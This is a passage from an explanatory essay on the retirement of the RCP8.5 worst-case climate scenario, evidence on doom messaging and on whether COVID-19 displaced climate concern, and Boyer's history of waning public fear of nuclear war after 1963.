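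RCP8.5 described a world with no climate policy and a fast-growing population, in which coal use grew fivefold by 2100 and carbon dioxide emissions roughly tripled. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather ran it through a simple climate model in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026) and got 4.9°C of warming by 2100. In 2011 the scenario did not seem absurd, because global emissions had risen by 30% in a decade, coal use had risen by nearly half, and clean energy was still expensive. But it was an extreme case even then. Its designers meant it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of published scenarios that assumed no climate policy, according to *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026).

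Modelers call a scenario without climate policy a baseline. There were many baselines, some with emissions as low as those in RCP4.5, but most climate scientists worked with only the four pathways. RCP8.5 looked like the world without climate policy because the other three seemed to show increasing effort to cut emissions. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems* (2020), a paper on coral reef experiments, describes the other three this way and calls RCP8.5 the "business-as-usual" scenario. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame this confusion on poor communication between the energy modelers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them.

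The label "business as usual" was also ambiguous. It can mean a world without climate policy or the path the world is on. *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026) quotes two prominent American scientists, Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, who in 2021 defended the label as "100% accurate" in the first sense. But RCP8.5 was only one of many possible worlds without climate policy, and by 2021 many countries had climate policies. Most readers would probably have understood the label in the second sense.

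### The case against RCP8.5 and the case for it

In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5, and called the return to coal that it assumes "exceptionally unlikely". Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in January 2020 that scientists should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Ritchie and Roger Pielke Jr., one of the scholars who had attacked the taboo on adaptation, went further in 2021, arguing that the misuse of scenarios was distorting the view of the climate's future.

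Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, reported that RCP8.5 and its 2017 successor, SSP5-8.5, made up about half of all scenario mentions in recent reports on climate impacts by the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research. They warned that calls for still more work on catastrophe risked "crowding out" research on plausible futures. This is a distraction argument about researchers' limited attention.

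Modeling centers can indeed run only a few scenarios, as Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. But a scenario's share of mentions cannot show how much work on moderate scenarios researchers would have done without RCP8.5. It can also mislead about what they studied, because a paper that cites RCP8.5 may be about quite moderate warming. A simulation that reaches 5°C first passes through 2°C and 3°C, and scientists can use the results from those years to study warming at those levels.

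Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, defends high-end scenarios in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026). He explains that the last IPCC assessment averaged the models' results at each level of warming, and only SSP5-8.5 took enough models to 3°C and 4°C. He adds that a large change in temperature stands out more clearly from natural variation. His example of ice sheets is less convincing. None of the ice-sheet models in one project melted Greenland as fast as it is melting, even with the warming from RCP8.5, so Schmidt suggests that an excessive input might give a more realistic result. This may be acceptable as a stopgap, but it offsets one error with another of unknown size.

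Schmidt agrees that people have misused the scenarios. Banks and consultants treated them as predictions, and adaptation planners often assumed that a particular pathway was the most likely one. A town that built its sea wall for 5°C of warming when it should have expected 3°C could waste money, though some towns may reasonably want the extra margin. In the comments below Schmidt's article, Pielke replied that extreme scenarios have many legitimate scientific uses. Both accept RCP8.5 as an experiment but not as a prediction, so they disagree much less about the science than their tone suggests.

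Another defense of RCP8.5 was that it matched actual emissions. In 2020 Christopher Schwalm and colleagues added up the world's carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 and found that RCP8.5 was the closest of the four pathways to the total. They also thought it fit current and stated policies well up to 2050, according to TABLE, a platform for debates about food systems. Total emissions are a sensible measure because they largely determine warming, but the total still reflects the fast growth of the early years long after growth has slowed. McSweeney and colleagues note that annual emissions followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s and have since been closer to RCP4.5. A match up to 2020 is also weak support for the assumption that made RCP8.5 extreme, that coal use would grow hugely later in the century.

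Some scientists worried about the consequences if the critics won. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, complained that a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed had used Hausfather's earlier, similar argument to dismiss the need for rapid emission cuts. Climate-skeptical think tanks have used adaptation in much the same way. It is unclear whether either argument changed anyone's mind.

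### The complaint that research neglected catastrophe

*Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Kemp, Xu and colleagues, makes the opposite complaint. It calls the possibility of climate change leading to the collapse of societies or even human extinction "a dangerously underexplored topic". They wanted research on mass deaths, on how fragile societies are, and on how one disaster sets off others, as when a cyclone destroys the power supply just before a deadly heatwave. They also proposed an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change.

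Part of their evidence comes from *Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021). *Betting on the best case* searched IPCC reports from 2013 to 2019 for every temperature written in the form "3°C". It then compared each temperature's share of the mentions with its probability if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million, up from a little over 410 at the time. Warming of 3°C or more had a probability of about two thirds but got just over 10% of the mentions. Warming of 6°C or more had a probability of 10% and got less than 1% of the mentions. More than half of all mentions were of 1.5°C, partly because governments had asked the IPCC for a special report on that target.

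The result depends heavily on the assumed greenhouse gas concentration. Without the special report, how often each temperature is mentioned roughly matches its probability at 550 parts per million, which is where the policies and plans of 2020 would have led. Jehn and colleagues also acknowledge that many mentions of higher temperatures do not refer to global warming, so the real coverage of extreme warming is probably even thinner. For example, the 2014 impacts report mentions 8°C three times, once as a temperature that suits salmon. But mentions of 1.5°C and 2°C often just refer to the targets of the Paris Agreement, so a high count need not mean that scientists study those temperatures more.

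Burgess and colleagues counted mentions of scenarios and Jehn and colleagues counted mentions of temperatures, so both results can be correct. A sentence about crop losses "under RCP8.5" adds only to the first count because it gives no temperature. Even a field full of RCP8.5 studies could neglect catastrophe. A hundred papers might each estimate the effect of extreme heat on one crop without anyone asking what happens to food prices, migration and war if several harvests fail together. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue similarly in *Reply to Burgess et al* that an emissions scenario is not an assessment of extreme risk.

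Warming depends not only on emissions but also on how sensitive the climate is and how much carbon dioxide forests, soils and oceans absorb or release. In Hausfather's calculations, SSP5-8.5 leads to between 3.5°C and 6.2°C of warming in 2100, and the highest of the new scenarios to between 2.6°C and 4.4°C. These ranges overlap, so the lower emissions could cause more warming in a very sensitive climate than the higher emissions would in a less sensitive one. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024) puts the chance that emissions in 2100 exceed those of SSP5-8.5 at well below 1%. That is a strong reason not to expect such emissions, but it is not an estimate of the chance of extreme warming.

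Kemp and colleagues go too far when they illustrate the overall risk. They list five factors that determine it: emissions, the climate's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and human reactions. If each has a 99% chance of turning out without catastrophe, they reason, the overall chance of catastrophe is still 5% (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049). The 99% is an assumption, and the calculation treats failure in any one factor as enough for catastrophe. If catastrophe required several failures together, such as high emissions, a very sensitive climate and fragile societies, independent 1% chances would make it extremely unlikely. The chances are not independent, as Kemp and colleagues say, so neither calculation is a good guide.

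Catastrophe research may well deserve more effort, because very bad outcomes matter more than their probability alone suggests. But neither count shows that research on one kind of future displaced research on another.

### The retirement of 2026

In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues published the design of the scenarios for the next IPCC assessment. They wrote that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. They also dropped the most optimistic pathways because emissions did not fall after 2020 as those pathways had assumed. The table uses Hausfather's estimates, which are comparable because they come from one simple climate model.

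| Scenario | Main assumption | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 (2011) | No climate policy, huge growth in coal use | 4.9°C |
| SSP5-8.5 (2017) | No climate policy, growth powered by fossil fuels | 4.7°C |
| High (2026) | Governments roll back current policies | 3.3°C |
| Medium (2026) | The policies of 2025 continue | 2.9°C |
| Very low (2026) | Emissions fall as fast as is plausible | 1.6°C |

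Pielke called the retirement the most significant development in climate research in decades. Schmidt called it a routine update that modelers had planned for years. The process was routine, but this was the first time the top of the range of projected warming had fallen. The highest scenarios in the three previous generations of models had all led to between 4.6°C and 4.9°C of warming.

The new high scenario is 1.4°C cooler than SSP5-8.5, but this does not mean that the world has avoided 1.4°C of warming. Hausfather and colleagues estimated how much warming recent progress had avoided. They used the average of the published baselines, about 3.5°C, as the warming expected without that progress. Current policies led to 2.8°C in the provisional version of the medium scenario that they used, so progress accounts for about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C gap between the old worst case and current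 policies. The other 1.0°C had never been likely. The estimate could easily be off by a few tenths of a degree, but two forecasts from before the Paris Agreement, of 3.5°C and 3.6°C, support the 3.5°C baseline.

High warming is still possible. If current policies continue, Hausfather puts the chance of reaching 4°C at about 3% by 2100 and 25% by 2150. Under the new high scenario, the chance is about 60% by 2150. The IPCC has also raised its assessment of the risks at any given temperature, so 3°C now looks more dangerous than it did when RCP8.5 was new.

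### The cost to credibility

On 16 May 2026 President Trump wrote on social media that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He accused Democrats of using them to scare Americans and fund "bogus research programs". McSweeney and colleagues replied that the IPCC had made no such admission, does not produce the scenarios, and had no part in deciding when to retire them. Hausfather and colleagues added that Trump's own administration was rolling back climate policy and keeping coal plants open, which is roughly what the new high scenario assumes.

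An executive order from Trump's White House a year earlier had been more careful. It cited federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science, and noted that scientists had warned against presenting the scenario as a likely outcome. Hausfather and Peters had indeed given that warning in 2020. In *RCP8.5*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, takes this valid criticism much further, claiming that the scenario "propped up the climate 'crisis' narrative" and misinformed many costly rules.

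It is hard to say how much credibility climate scientists lost, because none of the commentary on either side compares trust in them among people who did and did not hear about RCP8.5's retirement. Trump had attacked climate science for years and would surely have found something else to attack. Still, calling the worst case "business as usual" clearly made climate scientists harder to defend. Van Vuuren can truthfully say that RCP8.5 was never a likely outcome, but this does not help much with readers who were told for a decade that it was.

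A warning that states its condition can remain reasonable even after the danger is averted, as "If coal use grows fivefold, the world will warm by nearly 5°C" does when coal use levels off. Without the condition, the warning becomes "The world is heading for 5°C", which turns out to be false, and progress then makes the people who gave the warning look wrong.

Jennifer Morris, an energy modeler at MIT, compares worst-case scenarios to insurance, which people buy against outcomes they do not expect. But she told Harvey (2026), in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*, that scientists' reluctance to attach probabilities made RCP8.5 easy to misunderstand. Van Vuuren and colleagues still give none, because any figures would depend on subjective judgments that many of their peers do not share. They do say they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between.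 A rough probability that experts dispute would probably still mislead fewer people than no probability.

### Fear and fatalism

Some critics of alarming messages accept that the danger is real but worry about their effect on the audience. Michael Mann, the climate scientist who defended the old baseline, has said that doomism has "overtaken denial" as a threat to climate action. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, support Kemp's research agenda but fear that it could make climate change seem unsolvable and lead to hopelessness and inaction. Kemp and colleagues answer that knowledge of the worst cases can also move people to act, and that studies comparing hopeful with fearful messages have mixed results.

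Fear and fatalism are easy to confuse, but fear should make people more willing to act, and fatalism should make them less willing. The benefit a person sees in acting depends on how bad the disaster would be and how much action would reduce its probability. Someone who thinks disaster is 80% likely without emission cuts and 30% likely with them has a strong reason to support the cuts, and a stronger one if the disaster seems worse. Someone who thinks it is 95% likely either way has no reason to support them, however bad the disaster seems. Warnings of terrible consequences can therefore help if people still believe that their efforts make a difference, but they can do harm if they persuade people that nothing does.

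*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), is the largest relevant experiment and tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a text about the effects of climate change, written in the "doom and gloom" style of much news coverage. It raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other intervention. The researchers also had trees planted for participants who chose to do a tedious task, picking out certain numbers from a long list. In some countries, people who had read the doom text did less of this task.

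Although this looks like doomism, with people spreading the alarm and then giving up, participants may just have been tired after an extra task. None of the interventions increased tree planting, and the doom text was not the only one that reduced it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to ask whether participants still thought action could succeed, and check whether those who had lost hope did the least work.

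Negative language is also associated with more engagement outside experiments. SciComm Bites' *Climate Doom Sometimes Works* describes a study by Sol Hart, Stuart Soroka and Dan Hiaeshutter-Rice of 2,724 email campaigns by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. The researchers scored each email's tone by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive ones and dividing by the total. Subscribers opened the more negative emails more often and clicked more of their links, even after the researchers accounted for topic. The study was observational, so the news behind an email could explain both its tone and the response. For example, an email about a government proposal to scrap a pollution rule will contain more negative words, and subscribers may click because the threat is urgent.

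The emails are also weak evidence about fatalism. An email that attacks a polluter and asks for a signature is negative in tone, but asking for one implies that signatures help. The recipients had chosen to subscribe, so they probably already cared about the environment, and opening an email takes almost no effort.

Behavior that costs money is harder to change with a message of any kind. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of them improved several attitudes to the environment, by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. The researchers chose the messages because other scholars had cited them often, not for their gloom, so the result is about short messages in general. It suggests that a single doom message is unlikely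 to reduce people's willingness to pay by much, since even the most-cited messages did not increase donations. Years of gloomy news might have a larger effect, which experiments of this kind cannot detect.

None of these three studies measured votes, laws or public spending, and the historical record does not settle the question either. Climate Action Tracker, a research group, estimated in 2015 that the policies then in force would lead to 3.6°C of warming by 2100. By 2026 its estimate had fallen to 2.6°C. RCP8.5 was in wide use for most of that time, so alarming scenarios did not stop governments from making progress. They may have encouraged it, or governments might have moved faster with a calmer message. Much of the improvement came from cheap solar power, and German and Japanese subsidies that began well before 2011 did much to lower its price.

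## Climate concern during the COVID-19 pandemic

The disputes over adaptation and worst-case scenarios were mostly about competition within climate policy. Climate change also competes with unrelated crises for public concern, and the COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers an unusually good chance to measure this. It was a natural experiment because a huge new threat arrived within weeks, for reasons unrelated to climate concern, while climate change remained as dangerous as before. If people have a finite pool of worry, they should have worried less about the climate in 2020.

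The pandemic was an imperfect experiment because it reached almost everyone at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, and because it brought a recession as well as a disease.

### The financial crisis of 2008

Many researchers expected climate concern to fall during the pandemic because they thought the 2008 financial crisis had reduced it. *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues?* describes an older precedent, in which a UN conference put the environment on the political agenda in 1972, the economic crisis of 1973 quickly pushed it off, and it did not return until 1987.

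Between April 2008 and October 2009, the share of Americans who said there was solid evidence of global warming fell from 71% to 57%. Kahn and Kotchen's *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle* (2010) cites these polls, but because much else happened in those 18 months, it compares American states using weekly Google search data from 2004 to early 2010. When unemployment rose in a state, people there searched less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment", and the two changes were similar in size. The comparison controls for anything that affected all states in the same month, such as Al Gore's Nobel Prize.

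Because internet searches measure attention rather than belief, Kahn and Kotchen also used two national surveys, from October 2008 and the turn of 2010. Rising unemployment was associated with less belief in global warming and less support for action against it. But each survey questioned different people, and the basic model did not separate the effect of unemployment from the effects of other national changes between the two dates. Between the surveys, hackers released climate scientists' emails, which caused the "Climategate" controversy, and the Copenhagen climate summit was widely seen as a disappointment. The polling firm GlobeScan, which tracked opinion in 14 countries, found that concern kept rising as the recession began and fell sharply only later, in the West but not in Brazil, Russia, India and China. GlobeScan suspects that the summit and the emails caused the fall.

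These events can't explain everything. Climate Strategies' *How to engage people with climate change in times of COVID-19* describes an analysis of more than 155,000 survey responses from 28 European countries between 2008 and 2017, which also linked rising unemployment to lower climate concern. But Beiser-McGrath (2022) points out in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* that studies following the same individuals through a downturn typically find no such effect. The financial crisis probably drew attention away from the climate, but the evidence that it made people less concerned is weaker than researchers in 2020 tended to assume.

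### Surveys of the same people before and during the pandemic

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that people were causing it. In June 2020, 55% said climate change was the bigger threat to the future of the world, and 33% said COVID-19 was. When asked about the UK alone, almost equal numbers chose each.

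Evensen and colleagues also examined nearly 124 million tweets whose location data placed them in the UK. Tweets containing "climate" made up 0.145% of the total in the year to February 2020 and 0.064% from March to August 2020. The highest monthly share in the later period (0.085%) was below the lowest in the earlier one (0.104%). Attention to climate change on Twitter had more than halved, while the survey panel's beliefs had hardly changed.

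The Twitter figures also show how a low displacement rate can accompany a severe loss. Tweets containing "covid" rose from almost none to 1.511% of the total. If "climate" would otherwise have kept its 0.145% share, it lost 0.081 percentage points, and the displacement rate was 0.081/1.511, or about 5%. Nearly all the attention to COVID-19 therefore came from subjects other than climate change, but COVID-19 gained so much that 5% of its gain was more than half of climate change's original share.

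One weakness of the panel is the date of its first survey, April 2019. School strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and Australian wildfires followed over the next year. Concern may have risen until the winter and then fallen back, in which case two surveys 14 months apart would show no change. Evensen and colleagues recognize that these events might have offset the pandemic's effect, though they doubt that protests could match the effect of something so close to people's lives.

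Beiser-McGrath used a later starting point and did find a decline in concern. The data came from the British Election Study, which surveyed a large panel in November 2019 and again in June 2020. On a scale from 0 (full priority for the economy) to 10 (full priority for the environment), the average answer moved about a quarter of a point towards the economy. The share of people who named climate change or the environment as the most important issue fell by about one percentage point.

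Both questions, like the polls Zhu used, are designed to make issues compete. Climate change did lose a little political standing, but the result doesn't show that people became less worried about it.

In *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) used a Norwegian survey to measure climate worry directly. They followed 7,998 people from January 2020 to January 2021 and found a small but statistically significant fall. In the full samples, which include people who answered only once, average worry fell from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. The fall was clear among people born before 1980 but not among younger people.

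If worry about the virus had used up people's capacity to worry about the climate, those who feared infection most should have lost the most climate worry. Gregersen and colleagues found no such relationship among the 2,065 people who answered both sets of questions. People who worried more about infection were slightly more worried about the climate. But Norway had few COVID-19 deaths, and most respondents were not very afraid of catching the virus, so their fear may have been too mild to displace other worries.

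Sisco and colleagues studied the United States, Italy and China, and measured attention and worry separately. A poster on an early version of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), lists about 15,000 survey responses from December 2019 to August 2020, another 5,000 from a representative American sample, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As COVID-19 cases rose in the six cities they followed, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about both rose. When a person's worry about COVID-19 grew, their worry about climate change tended to grow too.

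The paper published in 2023 is a little more cautious, concluding that there may be a finite pool of attention but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. People's sense that the two threats were related accounted for only part of the positive link between the two worries. Worry may also spread from one subject to another, or something else, such as isolation, may have darkened people's general mood and raised both worries.

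### Money worries and fear of the virus

In the surveys that found some loss of climate concern, the loss seems linked more to the economy than to the disease. In Beiser-McGrath's data, the shift away from the environment was strong among people newly afraid that they could not meet their living costs. *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues?* followed 634 Belgian parents from September 2019 to the summer of 2020. On average, their environmental attitudes did not change significantly, and they sorted and reduced their household waste slightly more than before. But parents who wanted to postpone green measures to save the economy became less favorable to environmental protection, while those who rejected the idea became more favorable. The parents' views on health and the environment did not predict a significant change.

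The researchers asked about postponing green measures only in the second survey, so these answers may be a result of the change in attitudes, not its cause. Still, the pattern resembles the one Kahn and Kotchen reported after 2008, and it can be explained without assuming that people have a limited capacity for worry. Unlike the virus itself, lost income can give people a reason to oppose climate policy, because they may be less willing to pay more for electricity even if they are as worried about warming as ever.

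### The evidence from Twitter and Facebook

Two political scientists at Stony Brook University, Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, reached the opposite conclusion from most of the surveys. According to the university's press release, *When society worries about COVID, concerns about climate change subside* (2022), they analyzed nearly 19 million tweets. About 8 million mentioned climate change in 2019, 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021. These totals fell even though Twitter gained users over the period.

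The year 2019 may be a misleading baseline, since protests had drawn unusual attention to climate change. But Smirnov and Hsieh also compared shorter periods and found fewer climate tweets when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, after accounting for news coverage, natural disasters and political events. The climate tweets posted at those times also contained less fear and anger. Smirnov and Hsieh take this as support for the finite pool of worry hypothesis, because fear is close to worry.

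*Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) extended the analysis to nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. Fear, anxiety and other negative emotions, measured with three word-based tools, again declined when COVID-19 surged. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. Any effect on worry seems to have been temporary.

Attention fell even more steeply on Facebook. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted every link about climate change or global warming that Americans shared on the platform from August 2019 to December 2020. Sharing dropped by 80% in the spring of 2020 and recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts. This suggests that people who had stopped sharing climate news could return to it quickly in response to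 such events.

### Why tweets and surveys can disagree

The average emotion in a collection of tweets can change even when nobody's feelings do, because people choose what to post and different people may post each month. A panel survey, by contrast, questions the same people each time, whether or not they feel like talking about the climate.

Suppose 100 anxious people and 100 calm people discuss climate change on Twitter. Fear appears in 80% of the anxious group's climate tweets and 20% of the calm group's. Before the pandemic, each anxious person posts three climate tweets a month and each calm person posts one. When the pandemic begins, the anxious people start posting about COVID-19 and cut back to one climate tweet a month each.

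| | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets by anxious people | 300 | 100 |
| Tweets by calm people | 100 | 100 |
| Fearful tweets | 260 | 100 |
| Fearful share of all climate tweets | 65% | 50% |

The number of climate tweets halves and the fearful share drops by 15 points, which looks like a loss of both attention and worry, but a survey of the same 200 people would find no change in worry. The Twitter studies could address this objection by tracking individual accounts to see whether each person's climate tweets became less fearful over time.

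Panels can also change in composition, because people drop out. A third of those who answered the first UK survey did not answer the second. In Norway, Gregersen and colleagues found that the people who dropped out had been slightly less worried about the climate at the start (3.43, compared with 3.51 for those who stayed). They measured the fall in worry only among people who stayed, so dropouts could not have produced it.

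Surveys are also limited because the interviewer brings up the subject, so the answers do not show how often people worry about it unprompted. Someone who has not thought about the climate for three months may report the same concern as before, despite having worried about it less often. Tweets do not have this limitation and may capture some of that decline. The panels are better evidence on the narrower claim that a new threat makes people take an old one less seriously, and they show little or no effect.

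### Climate laws and spending from 2020 to 2022

Many people expected climate policy to suffer. *Public expectations about the impact of COVID-19 on climate action* found Spaniards rather pessimistic, with some expecting old habits to return. Governments delayed some work, including the COP26 summit, which took place a year late in November 2021. But they also adopted large climate programs. In July 2020 EU leaders agreed on a €750 billion recovery fund. The rules for its largest part required each country to devote at least 37% of its plan to climate goals. In 2021 the EU set a legal target of cutting net emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. The US Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 provided about $370 billion for energy and climate.

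The European recovery fund would not have existed without the pandemic, so some of its climate spending was probably additional. How much is unclear, because the EU had announced its Green Deal in December 2019 and might have found other funds for it. The International Energy Agency estimated in July 2021 that clean energy had received only about 2% of the $16 trillion that governments worldwide had committed in response to the pandemic. Most of the $16 trillion, however, was emergency support for households and businesses, which would not have gone to clean energy in a normal year.

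The pandemic's effect on the American law is harder to judge. In December 2021 Senator Joe Manchin blocked a bigger bill, with about $555 billion for climate, citing inflation and the national debt. The pandemic had contributed to both, so it may have substantially reduced American climate funding by influencing his decision. But without the pandemic, the 2020 election might have gone differently, and there might have been no climate law.

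Surveys of public worry could not have detected any of this. Policy also depends on how much time ministers and officials have, what they can afford, and whether anyone is pressing them. A government that hears less about the climate for six months may do less about it, even if voters say they are as worried as ever. Attention may also affect support for policies. Gregersen and colleagues describe an American experiment, *Credible Threat*, in which people tended to support policies against whichever threat they were focusing on at the time, the virus or climate change.

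A fall in concern does not necessarily weaken policy. Kahn and Kotchen feared that the recession would damage climate policy and cited Proposition 23, a California ballot measure to suspend the state's climate law until unemployment fell below 5.5%. In November 2010, with unemployment around 12%, about three fifths of voters rejected it.

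## Fallout, reactor accidents and the nuclear arms race

Most people who worried about climate change before COVID-19 were still worried a year later, but American concern about nuclear war was far less durable. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem. In 1965 only 16% did, and the subject soon disappeared from the list of problems people named. In *From Activism to Apathy*, Boyer (1984) tried to explain why the public lost interest in nuclear weapons while they still existed.

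The public may have mostly feared radioactive fallout from bomb tests rather than the bombs themselves. The mass campaign of the 1950s was against this fallout, which governments could stop while keeping the bombs. Reactor accidents and accidents with nuclear weapons may also draw attention away from arsenals and deliberate war.

All of this evidence is historical and lacks controls. Nobody surveyed the same people before and after the test-ban treaty of 1963, and we cannot observe what would have happened if the Senate had rejected it. Arguments about causes have to rest on the order of events and a few comparisons with other countries.

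### The campaign against fallout

A nuclear explosion in the open air produces radioactive dust, which can drift a long way before it settles. In 1954 American hydrogen bomb tests spread ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The next year radioactive rain fell on Chicago. By 1959 wheat and milk contained strontium-90, which collects in bones because the body treats it like calcium.

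The best-known American campaign group was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, founded in 1957. One of its advertisements showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a small girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried." The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended testing in late 1958, and a year later 77% of Americans wanted the suspension to continue.

Fallout was a real hazard, but Weart, in *Images of nuclear energy*, calls it a "stalking-horse" for the problem of nuclear war. Even the leaders of the protests agreed that fallout was far from a leading cause of death. They hoped that a halt to testing would be a first step towards slowing the arms race, since new warheads are hard to develop without testing them. The plan was sensible as long as the halt covered every kind of test.

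The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to detect secret underground nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets offered two or three. They settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The US Senate approved it on 24 September 1963, to great public enthusiasm.

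The movement then collapsed quickly. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, attracted only 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Magazine articles about nuclear weapons, which had multiplied in 1954, became scarce again after 1963.

Testing continued, as the counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* make clear.

| Years | American tests | Soviet tests | Both |
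|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–58 | 151 | 75 | 226 |
| 1959–63 | 153 | 138 | 291 |
| 1964–68 | 229 | 75 | 304 |

Boyer points out that the United States conducted more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The comparison is a little misleading, because the testing suspension covered nearly three of the earlier years. Once it ended in September 1961, the Americans tested at a faster rate than they did after the treaty. But the total for 1964–68 is 50 percent larger than for 1954–58, when there was hardly any suspension, so the treaty clearly didn't stop weapons development.

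The history of the arsenals is less simple than critics of the treaty tend to suggest. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) lists 28,133 American warheads in 1963, a peak of 31,255 in 1967 and 24,104 in 1980, a decline of 14% over the whole period of public apathy. The Soviet stockpile grew enormously. In 1963 it held about 4,200 of the world's roughly 34,000 warheads, according to CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) puts the world total at more than 70,000 at its peak in 1986. Warhead counts also leave out improvements in the weapons, such as missiles that could each hit several targets.

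### Boyer's explanations

Boyer finds two popular explanations insufficient. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought that people numb themselves to a prospect too terrible to contemplate. Others blamed the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. But in 1960, when thousands of people attended a SANE rally in New York, the prospect was just as terrible and the contractors were already powerful. Neither cause can explain a sudden change, so Boyer suggests five things that were different after 1963.

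The first is that the danger seemed smaller. The treaty looked like progress, and others followed, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first agreements limiting missiles in 1972. Boyer concedes that people had some reason to relax. Fear of nuclear war reasonably depends on how likely the weapons are to be used as well as how many there are, and relations between Washington and Moscow did improve after the Cuban missile crisis. The timing fits this explanation well, since by January 1964 the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* was already complaining that the treaty and the thaw had turned public attention elsewhere.

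Boyer's second explanation is that the danger became invisible. Nuclear tests moved underground, civil defense drills became less prominent, and fewer novels and films dealt with nuclear war. According to Weart, the protests stopped when atmospheric fallout did. The dates fit this explanation equally well, because the treaty that made war look less likely also moved the tests underground.

The movement had continued through an earlier suspension of testing. There were no American or Soviet explosions in 1959 or 1960, yet the 64% poll result comes from 1959 and SANE's New York rally took place in May 1960. The comparison is imperfect, because fallout from earlier tests was still coming down and the suspension was temporary, which gave campaigners something to defend. Still, it suggests that the treaty's promise of a safer future did at least as much to end the movement as the end of visible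 explosions.

Visibility did matter elsewhere. France kept testing in the atmosphere over the South Pacific until 1974, and downwind New Zealand and Australia protested and took France to the International Court of Justice. In the United States, suburban residents protested in 1968 and 1969, at the height of the Vietnam War, against a plan to put antimissile sites near large cities. Local opposition faded after President Nixon moved the sites to remote missile fields.

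Boyer's third explanation is the peaceful atom, the promise that nuclear energy would bring cheap power, medical wonders and green deserts. Its chief promoter was Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, whose 1967 speech "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?" answered no without mentioning weapons. Boyer thinks these hopeful images partly offset the frightening ones. They may have helped keep people calm later, but the power program only gained momentum in the mid-1960s, and extravagant promises about atomic energy had coexisted with intense fear of the bomb throughout the 1950s.

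The fourth is that nuclear strategy became obscure and reassuring. Civilian experts at research institutes took it over and taught that weapons on both sides would prevent war by making it suicidal. This too came late, since Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, gave his best-known public account of "Assured Destruction" in 1967, three years after the Student Peace Union had disbanded. The theory was much older, but it had not calmed the public in 1959.

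### Vietnam and the New Left

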